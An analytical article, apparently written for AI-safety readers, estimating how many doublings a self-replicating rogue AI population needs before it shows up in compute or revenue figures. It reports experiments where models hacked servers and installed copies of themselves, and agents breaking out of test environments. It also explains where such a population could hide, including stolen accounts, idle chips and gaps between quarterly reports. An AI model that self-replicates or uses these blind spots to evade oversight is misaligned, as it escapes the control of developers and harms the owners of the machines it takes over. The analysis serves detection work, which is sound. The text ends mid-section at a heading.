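# How long a growing population of rogue AI agents could go unnoticed: doubling times and background computing use

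## Growing populations of AI agents and the arithmetic of doubling

An AI agent is a system in which a language model works through a task step by step, using the result of each step to choose the next. The model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that runs only when someone loads it onto suitable chips. An instance is one copy of a model running on its own hardware, and it can serve many agents at once. Normally a developer or a customer starts each instance, pays for it and can switch it off.

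A rogue population is a set of instances that run without the authority of any developer or operator and can add more instances. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, similarly defines "rogue replication" as a self-sustaining population that outlives its original task and keeps running "without any principal's authorisation", where a principal is whoever an agent works for. The arithmetic is the same whether a person released the first instance on purpose or an agent escaped during a test.

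A population of rogue AI agents would start small, perhaps as one instance on a couple of chips. That would add very little to background use, meaning all the legitimate computing it would have to stand out from. If the population kept doubling, it would eventually use enough computing to show up in somebody's usage figures. The time from onset (when the first self-sustaining instance starts running) to that point depends on how many doublings are needed and how long each one takes.

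### How a population could add instances

Rogue instances could break into other people's machines and run copies there. They could use a customer's stolen access to a commercial AI service, running on the provider's hardware at the customer's expense. Or they could rent hardware as ordinary customers, with money they had earned, stolen or persuaded someone to give them.

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, describe the break-in and stolen-access routes, and add that agents on a new machine could install either their own weights or a model that anyone can download. In Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute imagines the rental route, in which an agent contacts a cloud provider and moves to hardware its developer does not control. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic, quoted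 in Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*, say it might be a slow spread over badly secured devices, a fast one through data centres, or "a model that scams people for compute credits". The route determines whether the machine's owner, the account holder or the company renting out the chips is in a position to notice.

Laboratory tests have demonstrated parts of self-replication. The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025), a set of tests, divided replication into four abilities and tested them separately: obtaining the weights, deploying them on new hardware, acquiring money or computing power, and staying in place without coming back under human control. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues combined several of these abilities. A model broke into a server and installed a copy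 of itself, which then did the same to the next server. They had built the servers to be easy targets with no layers of defence, so the result gives little evidence about whether copies could survive after installation, which a population needs as well as the ability to copy.

Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, reported end-to-end replication in simplified tests at Anthropic. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), the model that directed the copying ran on a separate server because the target devices were too small to run it, and the software executive Gregory Kurtzer objected that the experiments showed no self-replication at all. His objection is fair for that set-up, because the copies could not have continued by themselves. It does not apply to the chain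 that Air and colleagues ran, in which each replica attacked the next machine.

Outside the laboratory, nobody has publicly confirmed a self-sustaining rogue population. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, sorts the year's events into agents breaking into systems and agents breaking out of their test environments, both of which have happened, and treats full escape as still hypothetical. Crawley and Tanaka likewise present their theory of runaway growth as a prediction of something not yet observed. News coverage up to late November 2026 has not confirmed such a population either. The serious OpenAI incidents covered in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, for instance, involved agents that were running on a developer's own systems or had broken out from them.

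A few dozen rogue instances would be too few to show up in any published total of computing use, so the fact that nobody has seen a rogue population doesn't rule out a small one. How small it would have to be to go unnoticed can be calculated.

### The doubling formula

Let N0 be the number of instances at onset and T the doubling time. After one doubling time there are 2 × N0 instances, after two there are 4 × N0, and after k there are N0 × 2^k. A stretch of time t contains t/T doublings, so the population at time t is

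N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/T)

The ratio t/T need not be a whole number. Real instances would copy themselves at different times, so the smooth curve describes their growth better than one that jumps once every doubling time.

Usually the size is given and the time is wanted. Call the size of interest N* (here, the visibility threshold, at which some measure departs from its normal range). Set N(t) equal to N*, divide both sides by N0, and take the logarithm to base 2:

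t = T × log2(N*/N0)

The term log2(N*/N0) is the number of doublings needed to get from N0 to N*. On a calculator without a base-2 key, it can be computed as log10(N*/N0) divided by 0.301.

Why should growth take this form in the first place? Crawley and Tanaka derive it from a simple balance. Over an interval of average length τ, each member of the population makes one attempt to add more. The attempt succeeds with probability q, a success adds κ new members on average, and meanwhile a fraction μ of the existing members is lost. The population therefore changes by N × (κq − μ) per interval. Because the change is proportional to N, growth is exponential:

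N(t) = N0 × e^((κq − μ)t/τ)

The doubling time is the t at which the exponential factor equals 2, which gives

T = 0.693 × τ / (κq − μ)

In an invented example, a copying attempt takes a day, each member adds an average of 0.3 new ones per day, and a tenth of the population disappears daily. The doubling time T is then 0.693/0.2, or about three and a half days. If losses equal additions, the population never doubles, and if losses are greater, it shrinks. Because T is net of losses, it differs from the time one successful copy takes, which usually suggests faster growth.

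The formula holds as long as T stays roughly constant. T will change if machines run short, or if larger groups of agents are better at acquiring hardware than smaller ones. Crawley and Tanaka are most interested in the second case. They offer their model as a framework for discussion, not a source of precise predictions, and the constant-T version calls for at least as much caution. It is still the right place to start, because the corrections for changes in T build on it.

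Suppose one instance starts running, the population doubles every three days, and somebody would notice it at 1,000 instances, a threshold chosen only to keep the arithmetic easy. Doubling from 1 gives 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024, so the population passes the threshold at the tenth doubling, on day 30. The formula gives 3 × log2(1,000) = 3 × 9.97, or 29.9 days.

On day 15, halfway through, the population is 32 instances, about 3 per cent of the threshold. On day 27 it is 512. In general, a population that starts from one instance has reached only the square root of the threshold at the halfway point. Anyone watching the total would see almost nothing for most of the month, then a large increase in the last week.

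### Which number matters more

Of the two inputs, the threshold looks like the harder one to pin down. It could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. That turns out to matter less than one might expect, because log2(10) is 3.32: a threshold ten times higher adds 3.32 doublings, whatever it was before. The doubling time multiplies everything. Starting from one instance:

| Visibility threshold (instances) | Doublings needed | Time if T is 3 days | Time if T is 30 days |
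|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 30 days | 299 days |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 40 days | 399 days |
| 100,000 | 16.6 | 50 days | 498 days |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 60 days | 598 days |

A thousandfold increase in the threshold (down a column) only doubles the wait, while a tenfold increase in the doubling time (across a row) lengthens it from one month to ten. Starting with ten instances instead of one has the same effect as lowering the threshold tenfold, which shortens the wait by 3.3 doublings.

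Effort is therefore usually better spent on estimating the doubling time, T, than the threshold. Zhou and Freeman suggest that a replicator living on household devices might have "a doubling time of days", which could mean two days or nine. The population would reach a threshold of 1,000 instances in about 20 days if T were two days, and in about 90 if T were nine. With T fixed at two days, the threshold would have to rise from 1,000 to more than thirty trillion to lengthen the time from 20 days to 90.

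The threshold still matters when growth is slow. If the doubling time T is 30 days, 3.3 doublings take about a hundred days, which is long enough to be relevant to someone deciding how often to check a figure.

### Why the count is in computing capacity

The number of agents, which news reports tend to count, is a poor guide to how visible a population would be. An instance can generate text for many agents in the same pass through the chips, and while one agent waits for a program to finish or a web page to load, the instance can serve others. One server can therefore run dozens of agents. If it goes from five to fifty, the agent count grows tenfold, but the population, measured by the hardware it uses, stays the same size.

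OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematics problem, according to Crawley and Tanaka. A rogue population of that size would need about 330 instances and 670 chips, assuming that each instance needs two chips and serves 30 agents. The true number of agents per instance varies with the model and the work. Someone who mistook each agent for an instance would estimate 20,000 chips, which is too high by a factor of 30, or nearly five doublings.

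Machines are no better as a unit for measuring the population. According to The Dispute Index, Zhou and Freeman split one model across 15 Android TV boxes, which together ran a single, very slow instance at 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second. But one data-centre server with eight high-end chips could hold four instances, each using two chips.

Crawley and Tanaka count "active AI systems, not machines, processes, or API calls", and they treat a controlling agent and its internal helpers as one unit if they act as one system. This suits their question of which systems can help the population grow. Detection depends more on how much hardware the population occupies, because that hardware uses electricity, takes up data-centre capacity and runs up bills. The common unit for this is the H100-equivalent, the AI computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip.

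The worked examples assume that each instance runs on two H100s, the hardware on which Air and colleagues ran the largest model that they had copy itself. Real instances could need more or less than this. A smaller model in the same experiments needed only one chip of an older type, while the computer scientist John Thickstun told Gulf News that the most capable current models need "massive data centers just to run them" and that few places in the world could host one. If he is right, a population of frontier models would have far fewer places to run than a population of small ones. It would also become visible after fewer doublings. With sixteen chips per instance instead of two, a population that starts with the same number of instances reaches any given number of chips three doublings sooner.

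Counting capacity also makes it possible to include agents that run on stolen accounts. These agents have no instance of their own, because the provider's instances serve them alongside paying customers. Agents that together use the capacity of two H100s count as one reference instance.

### First alarm, recognition and visibility

"When would anyone notice?" can mean three different things, and the answers may lie months apart.

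The first alarm is the first alert, bill or complaint that any instance causes, whether or not anyone understands it. Its date depends on how likely each instance is to cause one, and it could come on the first day, when there is only one instance. Recognition comes when someone able to act understands that separate alarms come from one growing AI population, so its date depends largely on people. The population becomes visible in aggregate figures when it reaches N*, the threshold for some broad measure, such as a share of world computing capacity or of a provider's revenue. The inverse formula gives that date.

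In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were not a rogue population in the sense used here, but the intrusion was known for at least three days before anyone traced it to them. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI detected unusual activity on 19 July, connected it to the intrusion and said so publicly on 21 July. The intrusion did not require a visible change in the world's computing use.

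People can also suspect a population of rogue agents that does not exist. IBTimes UK reports that after a run of computer outages in the United States in November, the Homeland Security Secretary passed on a contact's suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible. The causes turned out to be a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity. Ordinary faults produce alarms all the time, which is one reason an alarm caused by real rogue agents could go unread.

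The three events can happen in different orders. A fast-growing population could show up in aggregate figures while investigators were still treating the early alarms as unrelated break-ins. If the population has a doubling time T, a delay of length D between alarm and recognition multiplies it by 2^(D/T). A two-week delay lets the population grow by 38 per cent if it doubles every 30 days, but makes it 25 times as large if it doubles every three days.

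## How many doublings to a visible share of world capacity or provider revenue

The doubling formula gives the date when a rogue population would become visible in aggregate figures, but it needs the visibility threshold N* as a number of instances, and published figures are in chips, watts or dollars. Converting them requires assumptions about how much hardware one instance needs, which total to compare the population with, and what share of that total people would notice.

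Call the hardware per instance h, the total C (both in H100-equivalents) and the share s. The population reaches that share when it has

N* = s × C / h

instances. The number of doublings k from N0 instances at onset is therefore

k = log2(s × C / (h × N0))

Suppose the total pool is a million H100-equivalents and people would notice if rogue instances used 1 per cent of it. That is 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 5,000 reference instances at two chips each. Starting from one instance, the population reaches that size after log2(5,000) = 12.3 doublings. If one of the inputs is wrong by a factor of two, the answer is wrong by one doubling.

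### How much AI computing capacity exists

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, estimates the world total from chip sales and company disclosures. To add up different kinds of chip, its *AI Chip Users* (2026) divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations (fast, low-precision arithmetic) by that of an H100. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. An A100, Nvidia's predecessor to the H100, counts as about 0.315 in Epoch AI's sales data. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes the unit as an imperfect proxy, since real performance can differ from the specifications.

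In January 2026 Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put total AI chip sales at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. By May Epoch's estimate had risen to about 20 million sold by the end of 2025 (*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, 2026). Probably 12 to 16 million of those were running at that point, because installation takes a quarter or two.

Those figures are about a year old, and the market has more than doubled since. Two rough methods can update them to early December 2026.

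One way to estimate running capacity is to extrapolate from sales. If installation takes one quarter, the 20 million sold by the end of 2025 were running by the end of March. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that computing capacity grows 2.6-fold a year. Eight months at that rate multiplies the March figure by 1.9, to about 38 million by the end of November.

The other estimate starts from the 99 large AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks, whose computing equipment has a combined power capacity of 15.7 gigawatts. The five largest by power have about 1.1 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt. If the rest have the same ratio, the 99 sites hold about 17 million. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts their share of the world's deployed capacity at 46 per cent, so the world total would again be between 37 and 38 million.

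The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch's researchers derived the 46 per cent from their own chip-sales data. They also give it a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent, which corresponds to a world total of 22 to 57 million. Smaller sites may also have older, less efficient chips than the five giants. A round 40 million is a reasonable working figure. Every count of doublings based on it would fall by 0.9 if the true total were 22 million and rise by 0.5 if it were 57 million.

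### Doublings by share and hardware

With a world total of 40 million H100-equivalents, the counts for three sizes of instance are:

| Share of world capacity | Size in H100-equivalents | Doublings from one A100 | Doublings from one reference instance (two H100s) | Doublings from one eight-H100 server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 4,000 | 13.6 | 11.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.1% | 40,000 | 17.0 | 14.3 | 12.3 |
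| 1% | 400,000 | 20.3 | 17.6 | 15.6 |
| 10% | 4,000,000 | 23.6 | 20.9 | 18.9 |

With January's total of 15 million, the doubling counts for a reference instance would have been 9.6, 12.9, 16.2 and 19.5. Using that older total would therefore make the estimate 1.4 doublings too low, which is about four days if the population doubles every three days and six weeks if it doubles every 30 days. Doubling the total again, to 80 million, would add one doubling to every entry.

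The choice of hardware matters more. A population of small models, each on one A100, needs 4.7 more doublings to reach a given share than a population of large ones on eight-chip servers. But the small models can run on more machines and have less data to copy, so they might well double faster and wouldn't necessarily take longer to become visible.

All the entries are for a population that starts from one instance. If a group the size of OpenAI's 10,000 mathematics agents (about 330 reference instances) escaped together and kept running, it would need 9.2 doublings instead of 17.6 to reach 1 per cent of world capacity.

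### What share anyone would notice

Nobody has measured the smallest share of world computing that observers would notice. A comparison with ordinary changes in the industry gives some idea.

At 0.01 per cent of world capacity, the population would use 4,000 H100-equivalents. Researchers who look for AI data centres with satellite images and building permits can miss far more than that. Epoch AI says its list leaves out many data centres below 100 megawatts, which together could add up to significant capacity. At 1.1 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, a single site just under 100 megawatts could hold about 110,000, or nearly 0.3 per cent of the world total.

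A rogue population using 1 per cent of world capacity would occupy 400,000 H100-equivalents, more than the whole of Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre that was the world's largest in early 2025. The legitimate industry adds that much capacity very quickly. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, doubled its shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. The increase of 1 million was 2.5 times the capacity such a rogue population would use.

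A rogue population using 10 per cent of the world's running AI capacity would take up about as large a share as OpenAI, which used 10 to 15 per cent at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Other customers would find it hard to get chips, but they might blame the wrong cause. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, which Epoch attributed to rapid expansion at OpenAI and Anthropic. That explanation is very likely right, but a large rogue population that rented its chips would push prices up in the same way.

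A detection threshold below 0.1 per cent of world capacity is hard to justify, and 1 per cent is optimistic unless someone is already looking. A threshold of 1 to 10 per cent means 17.6 to 20.9 doublings from one reference instance, assuming growth doesn't stall.

### Smaller pools

Few people monitor world computing capacity, but thousands monitor the capacity of their own company or site. A given number of rogue instances makes up a larger share of these smaller pools.

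Epoch AI calculates that the five largest owners of AI chips (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. If the split has not changed, everyone else now has about 11.6 million H100-equivalents combined. This is the relevant total for a population of agents that can only break into less well-defended companies.

For a population that rents its computing, the relevant total is the capacity available to rent. There is no good world figure for this, but Epoch AI reports that Google says about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business. That would have been around 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Some of it runs Google's own Gemini models for business customers, so the part that anyone can rent is smaller.

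A population living on stolen access to an AI service draws on the capacity of the company that runs the models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Anthropic had 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 (90 per cent interval 842,000 to 1.72 million). Single sites are smaller. According to Epoch AI's site data, Colossus 1 has about 280,000, and a CoreWeave data centre in Marble, North Carolina, had 79,000 in May 2026.

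| Pool | Capacity in H100-equivalents | Reference instances at 1% | Doublings from one |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 40,000,000 | 200,000 | 17.6 |
| Outside the five largest owners | 11,600,000 | 58,000 | 15.8 |
| Google's cloud business, end of 2025 | 2,000,000 | 10,000 | 13.3 |
| Anthropic, end of 2025 | 1,190,000 | 5,950 | 12.5 |
| Colossus 1 | 280,000 | 1,400 | 10.5 |
| CoreWeave, Marble | 79,000 | 395 | 8.6 |

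The top and bottom rows are nine doublings apart, which gives almost a month of warning at a doubling time of three days. But the lower rows apply only if the population is concentrated in the pool concerned. If 1,400 reference instances were all running in Colossus 1, they would use 1 per cent of its capacity. If they were spread evenly across the world's data centres, they would use 0.007 per cent of each, and the managers at Colossus 1 would be no more able to notice them than anyone else.

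Rogue agents are unlikely to spread evenly, because instances that depend on one kind of security hole or one set of stolen passwords would cluster where that method works. An estimate should therefore use the smallest pool in which the population would probably concentrate, then repeat the calculation with the world total to cover the case where the population spreads out.

### Revenue instead of capacity

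When rogue instances rent chips or run up charges on stolen accounts, the money appears in somebody's revenue. The calculation has the same form. If p is what one instance costs per year and R is the provider's yearly revenue, then

k = log2(s × R / (p × N0))

If renting two H100s costs $5 to $8 an hour, a reference instance running all year costs about $57,000 at the midpoint of $6.50. One per cent of a provider's revenue of $100 billion a year is $1 billion, which would pay for about 17,600 instances. A population that starts with one instance reaches that size after 14.1 doublings.

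The assumed price of $2.50 to $4 per chip per hour is plausible for a small customer. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI, while its capacity grew from about 386,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents. If its capacity averaged roughly a million over the year, it paid about $1.80 per H100-equivalent per hour. Prices have since risen 30 per cent, which would take that to about $2.40, just below the assumed range, and a customer without OpenAI's bargaining power would expect to pay more. Halving or doubling the assumed price would change the number of doublings by only one.

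Actual sums can replace the round $100 billion. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. Anthropic's spending was reportedly about to reach $6 billion a quarter, or $24 billion a year. Both companies rent most of their chips, so cloud providers would receive roughly $74 billion a year from them. Anthropic's own sales were running at about $45 billion a year by May, and it had agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of a neighbouring site.

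| Revenue | Yearly amount | Reference instances at 1% | Doublings from one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent from Anthropic for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 | $15 billion | 2,630 | 11.4 |
| Anthropic's sales, May 2026 rate | $45 billion | 7,900 | 12.9 |
| Cloud providers' receipts from OpenAI and Anthropic | $74 billion | 13,000 | 13.7 |
| Round example | $100 billion | 17,600 | 14.1 |

The count for Anthropic's sales is probably too high, because Anthropic charges customers for text, which sells for more than it costs to rent the chip that generates it. Anthropic had sales of $45 billion a year and spent $24 billion on computing, so it took in about $1.90 for each dollar of computing. Much of that computing went into research and training. If only half served customers (OpenAI's split in 2025 was roughly even), each dollar spent serving them brought in about $3.75. Agents on stolen Anthropic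 accounts that used as much capacity as one reference instance would generate between $107,000 and $214,000 a year in charges, rather than $57,000. Those charges would reach 1 per cent of Anthropic's sales after 11 or 12 doublings.

One per cent of revenue is still small compared with ordinary growth. Anthropic's spending on computing was reportedly set to double from $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second. That increase, equal to $12 billion a year, would rent 210,000 reference instances, slightly more than 1 per cent of the world's AI capacity. A rogue population of that size would look like another large customer to the companies that rent out chips.

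Provider revenue also depends on how the population gets its computing. If it breaks into machines that their users own, no provider earns anything, and the owners pay for the electricity and lose some capacity. If the machines are already rented, the customer may keep paying the same amount for fewer useful results, so the provider's revenue does not change. Free trial credits bring in no money either, so the extra use only adds to the provider's costs.

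Stolen accounts do produce charges, at least at first, and these go to the victim, whose bill is far smaller than the provider's revenue. One reference instance costs about $4,750 a month. Even before the population doubles, that is a 24 per cent increase for a company that normally spends $20,000 a month on cloud computing. The provider records a sale, which it may have to reverse months later if the victim refuses to pay. The victim could therefore raise the first alarm long before the population shows up in any aggregate figure.

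### When the background is growing too

Total computing capacity is growing fast, although the calculations so far have treated it as fixed. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. At the current rate, it doubles every nine months. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause between generations of chips.

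New capacity can double without total capacity doubling, but if additions grow at a steady rate for long enough, the total eventually grows at the same rate. The 2.6-fold yearly growth in capacity also gives a doubling time of just under nine months.

Let Tb be the doubling time of the background. The population grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) while the background grows by 2^(t/Tb). If the population's share at onset is s0, its share at time t is

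s(t) = s0 × 2^(t/T) / 2^(t/Tb) = s0 × 2^(t × (1/T − 1/Tb))

The share therefore doubles in

Ts = 1 / (1/T − 1/Tb)

When the background is growing, the population's share always takes longer to double than the population itself, whose doubling time is T. If T equals the background's doubling time, Tb, the share stays constant. If the population grows more slowly than the background, its share shrinks even though the number of instances keeps rising.

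How much this matters depends on which background the rogue population is compared with. Anthropic's annual revenue rate grew from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, doubling every 52 days. Spending on coding agents by OpenAI's own researchers has recently grown faster, doubling about once a month, according to an Epoch AI estimate that values usage at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The table shows how long a rogue population's share of each background would take to double.

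| Doubling time of the population | Against world capacity (270 days) | Against Anthropic's revenue (52 days) | Against OpenAI researchers' agent spending (30 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.0 days | 1.0 days | 1.0 days |
| 3 days | 3.0 days | 3.2 days | 3.3 days |
| 7 days | 7.2 days | 8.1 days | 9.1 days |
| 30 days | 34 days | 71 days | share stays constant |
| 90 days | 135 days | share shrinks | share shrinks |

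Growth in world computing capacity makes little difference when a population doubles every few days. A population that started as one reference instance and doubled every three days would reach 1 per cent of world capacity in 53 days, and growth in that capacity would change the time by only a few hours.

With a doubling time of 30 days, the same population would need 594 days instead of 528 to reach 1 per cent of the world's capacity if that capacity kept growing. Capacity would have grown 4.6-fold by then, so 1 per cent of it would be 920,000 reference instances rather than 200,000. Measured against Anthropic's revenue, allowing for growth at the early 2026 rate more than doubles the wait. That rate can't last (Epoch calculates that it would multiply revenue about eightyfold in a year), but a rogue population that began during such a surge would be well hidden while the surge lasted.

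H100-equivalents may also understate how fast the background is growing, because they measure arithmetic speed, while running agents depends heavily on memory and on communication between chips. Epoch AI used an index that includes these and found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for ordinary computing capacity. At the faster rate, capacity doubles every 166 days, and a rogue population that doubles every 30 days would take 37 days to double its share, rather than 34.

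Individual sites instead tend to grow in steps, when a new building opens, and stay level in between. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 1 remained at about 280,000 H100-equivalents from November 2025 to May 2026. While a site's capacity is level, Tb is infinite, and the population's share of the site doubles as fast as the population itself.

### How well anyone can forecast legitimate demand

To detect a rogue population in the total, someone has to know what the total would have been without it, and forecasts of AI computing have missed by much more than 1 per cent.

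The *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025 with the AI 2027 scenario of AI's near future, projected that world AI capacity would grow 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027. Epoch AI estimates that capacity tripled in 2025, to 20 million H100-equivalents. At the forecast rate, it would have reached only 15 million. The difference of 5 million would be enough to run 2.5 million reference instances. Anyone using the forecast to look for unexplained capacity that year would have had to work with an error of this size, although one year is not a fair test of a forecast that covers nearly three.

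Epoch's own rough outlook for 2026 was growth of two to three times, which would take the 16 million in operation to between 32 and 48 million by the end of the year. The difference between those two figures is 40 times the size of a rogue population at 1 per cent of world capacity.

A rogue population would be even harder to notice in provider revenue. Anthropic grew about tenfold in 2025. A forecast based on the same pace would have put its annualized revenue at $16 billion at the end of March 2026, but the actual figure was $30 billion. The unexpected $14 billion would have rented about 246,000 reference instances for a year. A boom in demand for AI that writes code and carries out tasks was enough to explain the difference.

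Fast growth is easier to detect because forecasts for next week are much better than forecasts for next year. World capacity grows by about 1.8 per cent in a week. A rogue population with a doubling time of three days would go from 0.2 per cent of world capacity to 1 per cent in one week, and to about 5 per cent in the next if nothing held it back. The second week's rise would be very hard to explain as ordinary demand. But detecting it this way would require weekly figures for use across many companies, and the public estimates come from quarterly accounts, permits and occasional satellite images.

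### What the totals leave out

Estimates of world computing capacity, such as Epoch's, count chips regardless of who is using them. A rogue population that took over every idle chip in the world would not change Epoch's estimate, because those chips were already counted. If the population rented so many chips that cloud companies ordered more, the estimate would rise, but the increase would look like normal growth.

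Electricity use is a closer measure of activity. Epoch AI notes that AI data centres typically draw 60 to 80 per cent of their power capacity on average, because some equipment is idle or under maintenance. If rogue instances moved 1 per cent of the chips from idle to full use, average consumption would rise by less than one percentage point of capacity, within a normal range that spans 20 points.

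Large amounts of hardware can also go missing from the records. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* leaves smuggled chips out of its figures for China, but cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that smugglers shipped more than 100,000 A100s and H100s there in 2024. That many H100s could run 50,000 reference instances. The estimate is very uncertain, which suggests that chips are hard to account for even when they have to be physically shipped across a border.

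Trade figures later helped expose some of this smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, and Epoch AI concluded that the pattern was consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The mismatch was visible because two governments had recorded the same shipments separately, whereas the total value of the trade would not have revealed the smuggling. A cloud company could similarly compare the work its machines are doing with the work its customers say they ordered, which would be a much more sensitive test than watching either total for an unexpected rise.

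How often the figures appear also matters. A population that doubles every three days could grow from one reference instance to 1 per cent of world capacity in 53 days, between two quarterly reports. One that doubles every 30 days would take about 20 months, long enough for six reports. But a quarter before it reached 1 per cent, it would still hold about 0.15 per cent, and the world's legitimate capacity would grow by about 26 per cent over that last quarter.

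## Estimating the doubling time

The doubling times used so far, 3 and 30 days, were assumptions. An estimate has to start from how the agents get new machines, whether by breaking into them, using stolen accounts or renting them. Break-ins have the best experimental evidence, because researchers have measured how often models succeed in copying themselves and how long it takes.

### From copying attempts to a doubling time

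Suppose each instance keeps trying to add one more. Each attempt lasts a time τ and succeeds with probability q. In that time N instances make N attempts, of which qN succeed on average, so the population grows from N to N × (1 + q). After a time t it has grown by a factor of (1 + q)^(t/τ). Setting this factor equal to 2 and taking natural logarithms gives

T = τ × ln 2 / ln(1 + q)

If every attempt succeeds, q is 1 and the population doubles once per attempt. If one in five succeeds, a doubling takes 3.8 attempts.

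If each success adds one new member and there are no losses, Crawley and Tanaka's formula gives a doubling time of 0.693 × τ/q, somewhat shorter than the result here. Their formula suits attempts of varying length, because copies that finish early can start copying early. The version here gives every attempt the same length, which is more realistic when most of the time goes into moving a large file and starting the model. The two results, which both ignore losses, differ by about a quarter at a success rate of 81 per cent and by less than a tenth below 20 per cent.

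### Palisade's experiment

The most useful measurements of q and τ come from Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group. They ran more than 1,000 trials, most of which used two isolated software environments on one server. One environment held the attacking agent, and the other held a web application with a single planted, easily exploited security flaw.

The agent received a prompt with a target to attack and instructions to install a working copy of a model there, along with the software that lets the model act as an agent. It had to find the flaw in the target and work out how to install the copy by itself. A trial counted as a success if the new copy answered a request.

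Alibaba's Qwen models copied themselves. Claude and GPT models could not, because their weights are not public, as Min (2026), in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*, explains. They installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. Air and colleagues report that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. Using the midpoint of 45 minutes, the success rates imply these doubling times:

| Model doing the copying | Model installed | Successful trials | Doubling time |
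|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 53 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 1.8 hours |
| Qwen3.6-27B | itself | 16 of 48 (33%) | 1.8 hours |
| Qwen3.5-122B | itself | 9 of 47 (19%) | 3.0 hours |
| Qwen3.6-35B | itself | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 9.6 hours |

The success rates exclude trials in which the model refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 trials, and Qwen3.5-122B in 77 of 124. This is reasonable because a model that refused to copy itself would not start a rogue population. If later copies sometimes refused, growth would be slower than the table suggests, though a refusal probably takes much less time than a failed attempt.

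Uncertainty about the length of an attempt affects the estimated doubling time more than the small number of trials does. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 trials, so the 95 per cent interval for its true success rate is about 65 to 90 per cent, which corresponds to a doubling time between 49 and 62 minutes. By comparison, the doubling time is 35 minutes if an attempt takes 30 minutes and 70 minutes if it takes an hour.

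Many of Qwen3.5-122B's failures came when it had to hand the copying over to a second agent, a step that better software might fix. The model gained full control of the target in 30 of the 47 trials, but only 15 of the second agents started, and nine finished copying. If all 30 break-ins had led to a working copy, the doubling time would have been 63 minutes instead of three hours.

The implied doubling time fell from 9.6 hours for Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, to 53 minutes for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Even a model that never failed would need 45 minutes per doubling, so any large further reduction would have to come from faster copying or from attacking several machines at once.

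### Whether the copies can copy

A population grows only if the copies can make more copies. Air and colleagues tested this by using successful copies of Qwen3.5-122B as the attackers in new trials. The first generation had a success rate of 19 per cent, the second 9 per cent (10 of 114) and the third 6 per cent (6 of 94). Each generation faced different security flaws, so the decline does not prove that the copies were less capable than the original.

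In most of these trials, the researchers' software started the next attack. In a stricter version, the agent that had installed the new copy also had to start that copy attacking the next target. Qwen3.5-122B produced a working copy in 2 of 32 such trials (about 6 per cent), which implies a doubling time of almost nine hours. The success rate is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 2 to 20 per cent. But the stricter trials are closer than those behind the 19 per cent figure to what a population would need to do without help.

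The team also ran an uninterrupted chain of copies over the internet with Qwen3.6-27B, using four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. After a single prompt, the model made three copies in 2 hours and 41 minutes, or one every 54 minutes. The researchers stopped the experiment while the last copy was still working.

This run is good evidence for the copying time, but it is not a measured doubling time. Only the newest copy attacked another machine at each step, so the population grew by one instance at a time and ended at four. If the earlier instances had also kept copying with the same success, there would have been eight.

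### The simulator and its assumptions

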